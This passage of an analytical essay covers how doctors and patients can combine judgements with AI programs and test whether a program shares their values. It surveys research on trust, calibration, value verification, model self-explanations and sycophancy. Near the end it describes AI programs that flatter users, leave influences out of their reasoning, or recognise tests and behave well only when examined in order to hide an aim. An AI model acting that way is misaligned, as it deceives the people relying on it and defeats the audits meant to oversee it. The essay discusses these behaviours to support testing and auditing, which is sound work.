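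An even larger difference depended on who was better alone. When people outperformed the machine, the pair beat both (+0.46). When the machine outperformed people, the pair did worse than the machine (−0.54). Three tasks from one of the experiments had the same design and equally accurate AI, and two of them illustrate this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
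| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People had the final say in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The people who needed help with hotel reviews were probably also bad at recognising good help. If this is right, better models will often make complementarity harder, because AI will outperform people on more tasks. In the 2026 analysis, AI already outperformed people by a wide margin on decision tasks, while the two were closer on creation tasks.

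Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. This doesn't show that explanations helped, because the experiments differed in many other ways and the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The 2026 analysis also had only 54 experiments for comparing the pair with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each step. Since they included only peer-reviewed work, the newest models are probably under-represented.

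### Learning when to follow the machine

People might learn from practice whom to believe, but only if they find out who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with a language model. The model argued for the answer the researchers assigned. It had a record of always being right for some people and always being wrong for others.

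When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed language models with a good record 67% of the time and models with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the good models 38% of the time and the bad ones 48%, so consistently bad advice did not make people less likely to follow a model. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In a comparison with human advisers, people followed the language models 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

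The most worrying result for the second condition is that the models were more persuasive when arguing for a correct answer than for a wrong one only if the participant had been confident at the start. A doctor who is unsure, and so has most reason to ask, may be the least able to tell good arguments from bad ones. The participants were not experts on the questions, so doctors might do better in their own field, but hospitals can't give them immediate feedback on most decisions. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should directly test how people learn to adapt to an AI partner.

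A program can also help by stating how confident it is. Researchers usually want this confidence to be calibrated, meaning that of the patients given a 60% chance of infection, 60% are infected. But a calibrated figure can still mislead a sensible doctor. Suppose the program gives 200 patients a 60% chance, and the doctor is worried about half of them because of a misleading symptom. Of the patients she worries about, 50% are infected, and of the others, 70%. The program is right on average, but if she first treats the patients for whom both her own worry and the program's estimate are highest, she will start with the half less likely to be infected.

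*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) defines alignment as the absence of such reversals. If both parties are at least as confident of infection in one case as in another, the probability of infection should not be lower in the first case. The maximum alignment error is the size of the largest reversal, here 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. If it is zero, some rule that gives more weight to higher confidence from either party is optimal, and if it is small, some such rule is nearly optimal. This definition concerns probabilities and does not measure whether the two parties share values.

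*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They stated their confidence, saw an AI program's, and could then change their guess. The program was equally well calibrated in three groups, but the researchers varied which cards players saw to change how well the players' confidence aligned with the program's. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in the worst-aligned group and 0.06 in the best-aligned.

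When their first guess was the worse bet, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the worst-aligned group. In a fourth group, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez kept the misleading cards but adjusted the program's confidence, using data on how earlier players' confidence related to the outcome. This cut the error from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved final guesses by about 2 points, though the evidence for that improvement was strong only where the first guess was already the better one.

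The smaller figure is more relevant to hospitals because they can adjust a program's confidence but can't choose which symptoms a doctor notices. In the infection example, an adjusted program would show 50% for the patients the doctor worries about and 70% for the others. The program would need her opinion first, and its figure would already include that opinion, so she would have little to do except follow it.

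People may also learn poorly from the confidence display that is best for the immediate decision. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people practised with an AI that was about 94% accurate and showed its confidence in one of three ways, then took a test without it. The paper concludes that the display best calibrated to the model is not necessarily the best for human learning. Such learning matters for joint decisions too, because a doctor who misjudges her own reliability will overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

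### Assigning cases in advance

The doctor and the program can avoid settling disagreements by dividing the cases beforehand. Under the approach known as learning to defer, software estimates who is more likely to be right about each case and sends it to that party. Suppose the 100 patients fall into two groups:

| Cases | Doctor's errors | Program's errors | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 routine | 14 | 5 | Program |
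| 30 unusual | 6 | 10 | Doctor |

If the program takes the routine cases and the doctor the unusual ones, they make 5 + 6 = 11 errors and score 89. To match that by discussion, they would have to settle 16 of their 19 disagreements correctly. The rule can also account for the doctor's time by sending her a case only when her expected advantage in accuracy justifies the extra work.

Learning such a rule requires past cases with known outcomes, along with what the doctor decided in each. It also requires the doctor's strengths to stay the same. A rule that fits one doctor may send the wrong cases to her replacement, and even the same doctor may get worse at routine cases if she never sees them. Assigning cases does not help when one member of the pair is better at every recognisable kind of case, because the rule will then send that member everything.

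Some evidence supports dividing the work between people and AI. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average result was positive (+0.22) but far from statistically significant. By 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had found that pairs with some division of labour did better than other pairs when each was compared with its better member working alone. Because that finding covers any split of the work, including into subtasks, it is only indirect evidence for sending whole cases to either the person or the AI.

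TANGO's publication list on CORDIS includes *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, a 2024 paper on a related method, in which programs decline to decide some cases. A rule for declining cases that maximises overall accuracy could be unfair, because it could send most of one group's applications to a slower or less reliable route.

### Experiments that vary the match in values

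Few experiments have isolated the effect of shared values. The closest to the treatment example are two from Jessie Yang's group at the University of Michigan, described in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023). Students guided a soldier through a simulated town, searching 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat, a recommender advised whether to send in an armoured robot first, and the student made the final choice. The robot took about 15 seconds to deploy, but if the soldier went in without it and a gunman was there, the soldier lost health.

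The recommender therefore needed a value weight for health against time. Each student completed three missions, with a different version each time:

- a non-learner, which assumed that the student had the same weights as the recommender;
- a non-adaptive learner, which estimated the student's weights to predict her trust and behaviour but kept pursuing its own;
- an adaptive learner, which estimated her weights and adopted them.

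In the first experiment, with 30 students, the recommender started with a good estimate of what such students wanted, based on earlier data. The three versions produced no significant differences in trust, workload or performance. Students were even less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner, perhaps because its small adjustments made it less predictable. In the second experiment, with 24 students, it started with no information about their weights, and adapting made a large difference:

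| Average in the second experiment | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust, agreement and workload were statistically significant, but the difference in performance was not. Performance combined the health and time remaining at the end, weighted by the priorities each student had stated before the mission, so it should have captured any benefit of shared values. With 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of the size observed, about a third of a standard deviation. The students may also have protected their results by overruling a recommender whose priorities they disliked, so that the mismatch mainly caused them extra effort and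 frustration.

Mismatched values should matter more in some situations than in others. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that they reduced trust mainly when threats were common. The scoring helps explain this. Deploying the armoured robot loses 10 points for time, and meeting a gunman without it loses 10 points for health. If health has weight w, time has weight 1 − w, and the chance of a threat is p, deploying the robot is better when 10wp is greater than 10(1 − w), that is, when w is above 1 ÷ (1 + p). This switching weight is 0.91 when the chance of a threat is 10%, and 0.53 when it is 90%. A person who gives health a weight of 0.7 and a recommender that gives it 0.4 therefore agree at the safer site and disagree at the dangerous one.

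Even in the simulation, matching values did not guarantee trust. When the simulated person and the recommender were both extremely cautious, trust was low because the person judged advice by its outcome. Each time the recommender suggested protection and no gunman appeared, the advice seemed to have wasted time.

Other experiments have measured influence instead of performance. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide who should receive a kidney, either without AI advice or with advice from an AI whose values were similar or dissimilar to theirs. The dissimilar AI changed more decisions overall, but when the AI and the person disagreed, people were more likely to adopt the similar AI's advice. Both can be true because a dissimilar AI disagrees more often. For example, if it disagrees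 in 40 cases out of 100 and persuades people in a fifth of them, it changes 8 decisions, while a similar AI that disagrees in 10 cases and persuades people in half of them changes 5.

In *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021), people also reported more trust in agents whose values they rated as closer to their own, although they may partly see similar values in an agent because they already trust it. But describing an AI's values can make people rely on it less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw such a description relied on the AI 20.1% less on average than those who didn't. The reduction was largest when the description did not compare the AI's values with the person's own.

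Sharing a person's values can mean giving the same reasons or reaching the same conclusion, and people don't always want both. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire and then gave them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's party or prepare for work. Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. One recommended the option that the person's values favoured and justified it with those values, one recommended the same option for other reasons, and one used the person's values to argue for the opposite option.

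When choosing whom to ask for advice, people picked the third adviser 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. Those who picked the third may have wanted a challenge that took their concerns seriously. Or the questionnaire may not have predicted what people would do, so the "opposite" option was sometimes the one they preferred. Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to construct the advice and did not claim that it predicted people's decisions.

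The preference for the third adviser faded when people chose advisers for new tasks. The share who preferred no AI at all rose from 12% for advice to 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on their behalf. People whose answers showed a stronger preference between the competing values were also more likely to refuse advice or a draft. People may therefore not let an adviser act for them even if it is designed around their values. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) similarly found that people considered AI more capable than human experts in ethical decisions but less morally trustworthy.

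None of these experiments varied the match in values separately from the accuracy of the machine's facts. They are good evidence that a match can change how people feel about a machine and how often they follow its advice, but they don't show whether people decide better as a result.

TANGO has not yet filled this gap, and its publication list on CORDIS contains no results from its four trials. According to CORDIS, early studies in the project suggest that people trust an AI's decisions more when those decisions seem deliberate, but the CORDIS summary includes no figures. If the effect is real, designers should be careful with it, because a program can look deliberate by pausing or listing considerations without becoming any more accurate. The project's publications include *Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?* (2024), by Sayin, Minervini and colleagues, on how language models can interact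 with doctors and correct them. This approach works only if the model can recognise when the doctor is wrong and does not simply defer to her.

### When trust in shared values hurts

Trust based on shared values helps the doctor only if she should follow the program more often. Suppose she can't tell who is right in the 19 disagreements, and follows the program in a proportion f of them. The pair then scores 73 + 12f + 7(1 − f), or 80 + 5f. If she learns that the program shares her values and raises f from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 82.5 to 84.5.

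Suppose she moves to a ward where the program has less information about the patients, and she is right in 12 of the disagreements and the program in 7. The score is now 85 − 5f, so the same increase in trust lowers it from 82.5 to 80.5. The program's values have not changed, and neither has her reason for trusting them. But she can only infer the program's goals from their shared values, not whether its estimate of a patient's risk is right.

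A patient can make the same mistake. Even a machine that gives side effects the same weight she does will recommend A if it underestimates A's side-effect risk by enough. She might have questioned that recommendation from a hospital that cared mainly about its death rates. Because the machine shares her priorities, she may assume that A is right for her and not ask where its risk figures came from. The kidney experiment suggests that this is a real danger, because people were more willing to give way to the similar AI when they disagreed with it.

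### What counts as an error

All the scores so far assume that everyone agrees on what an error is and how much each one matters. Suppose the doctor's 20 errors and the program's 15 include both missed infections and false alarms, and that a hospital counts one miss as being as bad as nine false alarms. A third option is to treat every patient whom either of them considers infected:

| Who decides | Misses | False alarms | Cases right | Cost |
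|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 3 | 17 | 80 | 44 |
| Program | 9 | 6 | 85 | 87 |
| Treat if either says yes | 2 | 17 | 81 | 35 |

These figures assume that the 8 shared errors are 2 misses and 6 false alarms. The program is more accurate than the doctor, and combining them reduces accuracy. By the hospital's own standard, however, the doctor is much better than the program, and the combination is best. The doctor is better than the program when a miss counts as more than about 1.8 false alarms. Recording only accuracy in an experiment would make this pair look like a failure. Software that learned to defer by minimising the number of errors could send the program the cases that the program is most likely to miss.

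No medical fact makes either treatment A or treatment B the correct choice. A researcher who scored decisions by survival would count the patient with a weight of 0.6 as wrong for choosing B, and would record an improvement if a program persuaded her to choose A. To measure whether the program helped her, the researcher would have to score her decision by her own weight, ideally one she had stated before the program could influence it. Bhat and Shi did this by scoring each mission by the preferences the student had given beforehand.

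## What test cases and questioning can show about a machine's aims

A patient's own value weight can also serve as the standard for testing a machine before she relies on it. A tester can give both of them many pairs of treatments and count how often they choose the same one, but the count depends heavily on which pairs the tester picks. If the machine's weight is 0.2 and the patient's is 0.6, they disagree only on pairs whose switching weight, the weight at which the preferred treatment changes, lies between those values. They would agree on a thousand pairs with switching weights outside that range, and this would be no evidence that their own weights match.

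### Choosing cases that separate one weight from another

If the tester knows the patient's weight but not the machine's, she should use pairs whose switching weights lie just below and just above the patient's:

| Pair | Fewer deaths | Fewer side effects | Switching weight | Choice at a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G or H | G: 20% death, 30% side effect | H: 31% death, 10% side effect | 0.55 | H |
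| J or K | J: 20% death, 30% side effect | K: 33% death, 10% side effect | 0.65 | J |

A machine that minimises expected loss and chooses H and J must have a weight between 0.55 and 0.65. The machine with a weight of 0.2 chooses G and fails on the first pair. A machine that passes can still disagree with the patient, but only about pairs with a switching weight in that range, where the wrong choice adds little to her expected loss. For treatments whose side-effect risks differ by 25 percentage points, as A's and B's do, it adds at most 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125.

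The tester should state the risks in these cases, because errors in the machine's risk estimates could make its weight hard to identify. The tester can then repeat the test with real patients' records. If the machine passes with stated risks but fails with records, its estimates are probably at fault, and changing its weight would be the wrong fix.

A longer series can show whether the machine has a stable weight at all. Suppose the tester keeps treatment A as it is, keeps B's side-effect risk at 5%, and raises B's risk of death in seven steps:

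| B's risk of death | 24% | 27% | 30% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching weight | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Machine with a weight of 0.2 | B | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Machine with a weight of 0.6 | B | B | B | B | A | A | A |
| Machine with no single weight | B | B | A | B | A | A | A |

No weight can produce the last row, because choosing A at 30% requires a weight below 0.40 and choosing B at 33% requires one above 0.52.

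In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built 100 series of this kind for language models. Each series contained seven versions of a statement, with one valuable property getting steadily stronger, and the models chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the series kept this order throughout. The best result was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Yet when the models chose between two versions from the same series, they picked the stronger one about 97% of the time.

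This standard is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure, even if the series rises overall, as most did. But for a patient whose weight is close to the switching weight, a small dip is enough to change the recommendation. Opus 4.6 also wrote the series, which may have helped it. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3% to 58.6%, so a hospital needs to test the exact configuration it will use.

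### Value alignment verification

In 2021, Daniel Brown, Jordan Schneider and colleagues worked out how short a test of this kind can be. The simplest form of their method, value alignment verification, makes three main assumptions: the person's values are a weighted sum of known features, such as the risks of death and side effects; the machine scores options the same way but with its own weights; and the machine always picks the option with the best score.

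The tester builds the test like this:

1. She lists the choices the machine might face and works out what the person would choose in each.
2. She turns each choice into a condition on the weights. Choosing B over A, for instance, means that w is above 0.4.
3. She deletes every condition that follows from the others.
4. She puts only the remaining choices to the machine.

Suppose a clinic offers five pairs of treatments, with switching weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. For a patient with a weight of 0.6, w must be above 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 and below 0.7 and 0.9. Any weight between 0.4 and 0.7 meets all five conditions, so the tester needs to ask about only the two pairs that switch at 0.4 and 0.7. With 5,000 pairs, she would still need only the two whose switching weights are closest above and below the patient's weight.

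With more kinds of harm, each choice corresponds to a line on a map of the possible weights. The lines enclose the area of weights that fit the person's choices, and the test needs one question for each edge of that area.

If the assumptions hold, a machine that passes will make the same choice as the person in every case on the list, including the thousands that nobody tested. Brown and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. They developed approximate tests as well, including for people who can't write their values down, and tried them on simple grid maps and a simulated driving task. In *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, Panigrahi and Patnaik extended the grid-map tests to scores that are not simple weighted sums.

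Language models don't fit these assumptions well. The test can skip thousands of cases only if the machine uses the same weight in every choice, and Ajayi and colleagues' results show that it often doesn't. The machine in the last row of the seven-step table would pass a test that used only the pairs at 33% and 36%, although it recommends the wrong treatment for the patient at 30%. A language model may also respond to features the tester left off the list, such as the patient's age or a drug's brand name. The tester can ask more questions and vary the details, but she then has a sample of the machine's behaviour instead of a proof.

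### How much a clean record proves

If a machine gives the wrong recommendation in a fraction p of a hospital's cases, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees no errors in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

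Even a 1% error rate would mean 200 wrong recommendations a year in a hospital that makes 20,000. The bound also applies only to the kind of cases the tester sampled. If she took all 300 from a ward where the switching weights are nearly always below 0.2, a machine with a weight of 0.2 could make no errors there but make wrong recommendations on another ward.

A sample from the whole hospital would be fairer but could still miss a rare kind of disagreement. If the machine and the patients disagree in one case in 200, there is a 22% chance that none of the 300 cases reveals it. The pair G and H would reveal it on its own, but wouldn't show how often such cases come up. A hospital therefore needs both designed cases and a random sample.

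The 300 cases also have to be independent. Testing 300 rewordings of one dilemma provides little more evidence than testing it once, and the same is true of repeating it 300 times with a model that nearly always gives the same answer. If the supplier updates the model or the hospital changes its instructions, the earlier results may no longer apply.

### Whether stated values match choices

Asking the machine what it values would be much quicker. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a common check on the answer, which is to ask a model for its guiding principle and then see whether it follows that principle in concrete situations.

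How closely a model's stated values appear to match its choices depends heavily on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 language models and 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy. They ranked each model's values once from abstract comparisons and once from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models always had to pick a side, the match between the two rankings varied widely. When the researchers allowed "equal" and "depends" in the abstract comparisons, and left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation for one Llama model rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed those answers in the dilemmas too, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below, because the models made so few definite choices.

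A supplier and a critic could therefore report very different figures for the same model without either lying. In medicine, "it depends" is often the best answer to whether deaths matter more than side effects, because the answer varies with the size of the risks and the patient. I would record that answer and ask what it depends on, which is more informative than forcing a choice or discarding the answer.

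Mahajan and colleagues also tried putting a model's own stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably improve the match between the ranking and the model's choices, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. A hospital that writes its values into the instructions therefore can't assume that the model's choices will follow those values.

Neither people's nor language models' stated values predict their choices very well. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a values questionnaire with choices in realistic scenarios, and found a correlation of about 0.4 for people and 0.3 for language models. This weak match is a good reason to test a machine's choices directly, but it is not a sign of deception, since people show it too.

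Those choices can change with how someone presents the case. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' verdicts were fairly stable under superficial changes to the text but highly sensitive to whose point of view the story took. The format of the question mattered as well. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 12 models chose compromises more or less often depending on whether the prompt mentioned ethics, feasibility or resolving conflict. A hospital that tests its program with neutral questions but then tells it to "find a workable solution" has not tested the program under the instructions it uses in practice.

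The order of the options can also matter, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes it as standard practice to present them in both orders. If a machine recommends A when A comes first and B when B comes first, the tester should record that it has no settled preference between them rather than average the two results, which would hide this.

### Questioning the machine

Test cases treat the machine as something to measure. TANGO's idea of interactive explainability treats it more like a colleague whose judgement people assess by talking to it. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, a mathematician at Oxford who works on genomics, make the case for this in an article for Warwick Business School. A neural network's function is spread across vast numbers of parameters, so they doubt that looking inside it will be practical as the only method. They recommend that people question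 the system in several ways:

- change an assumption, for example by asking what it would recommend if A's side-effect risk were 10%;
- ask for reasons, such as why it prefers A;
- check that its answers to related questions fit together;
- cross-examine it by pointing out that an answer conflicts with something it said earlier.

They also want people to judge a system over a long exchange rather than by one answer, and to keep questioning it after it goes into use.

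One objection is that the machine's reasons may have nothing to do with how it arrived at its recommendation. Chater and Myers reply that people have much the same problem. We can't observe the processes in our own brains, so when asked why we did something, we often make up a plausible story without realising it, which psychologists call confabulation. People still manage to work together because they challenge each other's reasons and notice when those reasons conflict. If this works for people despite confabulation, it could work for machines too.

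The article refers to decades of psychological research but doesn't cite any particular study. Even if people confabulate as much as it suggests, they have similar bodies and minds, which gives a doctor more reason to trust a colleague's account than a program's. Chater and Myers acknowledge this difference and concede that a capable system "may pass all these checks while still being unreliable in ways that matter". It could even be trying to deceive its users, so they still think studying its inner workings is important for safety.

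### Explanations as outputs like any other

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that asking a language model for its reasons is inherently misleading. If a model recommends treatment A and the doctor asks why, the model produces its explanation the same way it produced the recommendation, by predicting one piece of text after another. It has no record of the computation behind the recommendation, so its explanation deserves no special authority. Asking for the recommendation and the reason together doesn't help, because the reason still isn't a report of what happened inside the model. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe.

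Sarkar's main example is the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that the cases were in reputable legal databases.

I think this argument shows that explanations are not guaranteed to be accurate, but not that they are always inaccurate. The same trained model produces both the recommendation and the explanation. If it reliably favours treatments with fewer deaths, it may also reliably produce text that says so, much as a person can know that she always picks the window seat without knowing anything about her neurons. We would need experiments to find out how often this happens.

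In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested four small language models, each with and without extended reasoning. In one task, the models chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it. The models also named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni used 400 such problems to fit a formula with a weight for each attribute, then tested it on 100 new ones. Across drugs and two other subjects, the formula predicted 80% of the models' choices. The attribute the models named matched the formula's most important one only 61% of the time, and 57% of the time for drugs.

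The models' reasons were therefore informative but often wrong. They rarely named irrelevant attributes, such as the symmetry of the packaging. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the formula, which got a fifth of the choices wrong. Larger models might do better, but a doctor would be unwise to rely on a stated main reason that is wrong two times in five.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but it can also leave out things that affected the answer. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a problem and checking whether it appears in the written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Later models may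 behave differently. If they don't, a helpful-looking instruction from the hospital, such as "consider our survival targets", could affect a recommendation without appearing in the reasoning.

In 2020, the Swedish public employment service introduced a neural network to help decide which jobseekers get support. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) reports that the system lists ten factors that influenced each assessment but doesn't explain how they affected it. One caseworker said it was sometimes impossible to understand "what tilts the scale". The problem is smaller for simpler programs. For models that add up weighted factors, Berman develops a method that takes the reasons from the model's formula, so the explanations correctly reflect how the model works. In a workshop about spinal surgery, orthopaedic surgeons found these explanations informative and could interpret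 them correctly.

The treatment example uses a formula of this kind. With a weight of 0.6, the program can show that B's lower side-effect risk is worth 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, which outweighs its 0.10 higher risk of death. Anyone can check that these numbers produce the recommendation. This is another reason to weigh the risks with a formula and use the language model only to discuss the result.

Someone who sees only the conversation can't tell an accurate explanation from an invented one. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) imagine a man who asks a travel assistant why it recommended a place. It replies that he had mentioned a child and a love of the outdoors. He had, but he can't know whether either detail affected the recommendation. An accurate explanation can also fail to help. In another scenario, a health app answers a 72-year-old woman's question with a list of correct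 measurements. She finds it confusing and never raises the matter with her doctor.

Sarkar's argument doesn't rule out the most useful parts of Chater and Myers's method. When a machine says it would recommend B if A's side-effect risk were 40%, the doctor can treat this as a prediction and test it by giving the machine that case. The new recommendation is evidence whether or not the machine has any insight into itself. She can also repeat the question in a new conversation where the machine has no memory of its earlier answer, which she can't do with a colleague. Sarkar sees another use for explanations, as arguments. A good reason to choose A is worth considering even if it played no part in producing the recommendation.

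### Agreement offered to please the user

A machine may also seem to share the doctor's values because it tends to agree with whoever is using it. Training can encourage this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *PARROT* (2025) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of about 15,000 such comparisons, in which matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be chosen. *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that agreeable answers look helpful and so pass the usual tests of helpfulness. A model may also overstate its confidence in the user's view, which is especially harmful when the user is about to make a decision.

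Some forms of sycophancy are hard to notice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) counts it as sycophancy when a system leaves out an unwelcome concern, sounds as certain as the user, or gives up a sound position when the user objects without a new argument. A reply to a doctor who favours treatment A might therefore be sycophantic because it omits the side effect, even if it never explicitly agrees with the doctor.

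Sycophancy is easy to define when a question has a known answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives an example in which a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees. But the choice between A and B has no answer that is correct for everyone, and a good machine should adapt to the patient. The tester therefore has to separate the patient's values, which should affect the recommendation, from what she or her doctor already thinks the answer is.

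*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes two kinds of test. In one, researchers change the user's opinion and keep the task the same. In the other, they get the model's answer first and then push back. For the treatment example, the tester could state both the patient's weight and the treatment she is leaning towards:

| Patient's weight | Leaning towards | A machine that applies her weight | A machine that agrees with her |
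|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | A | A |
| 0.6 | B | B | B |
| 0.2 | B | A | B |
| 0.6 | A | B | A |

The machines differ only in the last two rows. These cases may be uncommon in practice, because patients who understand the risks usually lean towards the treatment that suits them. But a patient with a weight of 0.6 might lean towards A because her sister did well on it, and she needs a machine that doesn't simply agree with her.

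Sycophancy can also convince people with different values that the machine agrees with them. *PARROT* cites Cheng and colleagues' finding that models often endorse incompatible moral claims. If a doctor with a weight of 0.35 and a patient with a weight of 0.6 consult the same program separately, each may conclude that it shares her values. Comparing the two conversations would reveal the inconsistency.

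The test also needs a version in which the user expresses no opinion. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) asked models which group to save in a medical emergency. GPT-5.2 chose the young 57% of the time when the user stated no preference. The rate rose to 79–94%, depending on the wording, when the user preferred to save the young, but it also rose, to 63–78%, when the user preferred to save the old. Without the 57% baseline, a tester would have seen the model choose the young more often for users who favoured the young, and would have concluded that it followed the user's preference.

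### A questioning session

Suppose a hospital's chatbot behaves as though its weight were 0.2, and nobody has told the doctor. Her patient's weight is 0.6, and the chatbot recommends A.

The doctor starts by asking why. The program replies that A has the lower risk of death and that it has taken the patient's wishes into account. She can check the first claim against the medical evidence, but the second doesn't show that the program considered the patient's wishes, since the models in Basu's experiment gave the same kind of assurance even when their recommendations barely changed.

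She then asks how high A's side-effect risk would have to be for the program to recommend B. This is a much better question, because the answer implies a weight:

implied weight = 0.10 ÷ (A's side-effect risk at the switch − 0.05)

The program's answer is 40%, which implies a weight of about 0.29. A machine with the patient's weight would switch at about 22%. If the program's answer is accurate, it gives the side effect much less weight than the patient does. But so far her only evidence for this is the program's own answer.

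To check, she opens a new conversation and enters the same treatments with A's side-effect risk at 45%. The program still recommends A, so its earlier answer was wrong. If it is weighing the stated risks at all, it must give side effects a weight below 0.25. She should repeat the case with the treatments in the opposite order before she relies on this result. Even then, she won't know whether the hospital chose the low weight or it came from the model's training.

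When the doctor returns to the first conversation and points out the contradiction, the program apologises and recommends B for her patient. B is the right treatment, but the change is poor evidence that the program now shares the patient's values. The contradiction was about whether it switches at 40% or somewhere above 45%. The patient's risk with A is 30%, below both figures, so pointing out the contradiction gave the program no reason to switch. It may simply be responding to her disapproval. She can find out by objecting just as firmly to a recommendation that does suit the patient, and if the program gives way again, it is following her.

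Finally, in a new conversation, she tells the program that the patient's weight is 0.6 and that she leans towards A. It recommends B. When she changes the weight to 0.2 and says that she leans towards B, it recommends A. This is the strongest evidence in the session, because a program that only agreed with her would have given the opposite answer both times. It shows that the program can apply a stated weight to this pair of treatments, but not that it will do so for others. Her earlier questions also suggest that the program uses a low weight when nobody states one. This is a reason to ask each patient what matters to them and enter the answer before looking at the recommendation.

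Few doctors could do all this during a consultation, and most patients wouldn't know where to begin. An auditor could run the same questions on thousands of cases without access to the model's inner workings. Herrera, García and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in *Co-Explainers*, with different explanations for users, auditors and regulators, and logs that let people challenge a decision later. They haven't tested this framework. The logs would also need to cover ordinary consultations, because a program that can detect when it is being examined could answer every question well and still handle the next patient's case differently.

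## How to look for aims that ordinary conduct does not reveal

A test can reveal a hidden aim only if a program with that aim would probably fail it. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that its program puts the hospital's interests ahead of the patients'. A program with this aim would pass the hospital's test cases 20% of the time, and a program without it would always pass. If the program passes, the chance of a hidden aim falls from 10% to about 2%. But if a program with the aim recognised that it was being tested 80% of the time, and behaved well whenever it did, it would pass 84% of the time. A pass would then lower the chance only to 8.5%.

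### How well models recognise tests

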